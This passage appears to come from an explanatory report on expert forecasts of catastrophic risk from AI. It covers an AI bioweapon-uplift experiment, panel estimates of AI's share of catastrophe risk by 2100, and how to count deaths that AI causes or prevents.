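The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time with a threshold of 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Sixty-five answered again after seeing the experiment's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, and the median fell to 0.2%. They said their median would be 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The experiment is weak reassurance about late 2026, because the models available now are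 far more capable than those the novices used.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

### Which deaths count as deaths from AI?

A participant in the 2008 survey who expected ordinary AI to make engineered pandemics five times as likely had nowhere to record that, because the deaths belonged in the pandemic row. A reader who saw 30% for an engineered pandemic could not have told whether the estimate included any risk from AI.

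The biological-weapons study requires no choice between rows, because it counts every human-caused epidemic and compares the probability with and without a particular AI ability. The ability raises the estimated probability from 0.3% to 1.5%, so if AI had it, about four in five such epidemics would not have happened without it. Investigators might never find out, though, whether the people responsible for a particular epidemic could have caused it without that ability.

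This reading assumes that the AI ability itself raises the risk. In a world where models pass a virology test, other technology has probably advanced too, and cheaper laboratory equipment or better genetic synthesis could account for part of the increase in forecast risk.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause as well as from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put these chances by 2100 at 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert and then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. The Oxford survey's published medians do not allow this calculation. That survey had a total only for extinction, and its median for extinction from AI was about a quarter of the median total.

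Forecasters disagreed about AI's share partly because they classified disasters differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. Two forecasters could therefore assign the same probabilities to the same wars and epidemics and still report very different figures for AI. As more armies and laboratories use AI, the share of disasters that involve it will rise, even if the total risk stays the same.

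A comparison of total risk in the two scenarios would not depend on which cause a disaster is attributed to. Dividing the experts' 2% for AI in the slow scenario by AI's share of roughly 30% suggests a total risk of about 7% by 2100, compared with 15% in the rapid scenario. This is only a rough guess because it combines two medians. If it is about right, rapid progress adds about eight percentage points to the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

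Comparing totals also takes account of deaths that AI prevents, which a count of the deaths it causes leaves out. One of the MIT experts raised this issue using a common formula for kidney function, which overestimates it in some groups of patients. Those patients are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The obvious alternative is an expensive blood test, which their insurance might not cover. The expert asked whether the formula's harm should be measured against the blood test or against having no test. Over several decades, an AI system used in hospitals worldwide might misdiagnose a million people who then died, and save several million others. The deaths it caused would be enough to meet the lowest Oxford threshold, but total deaths would be lower than in a world without it.
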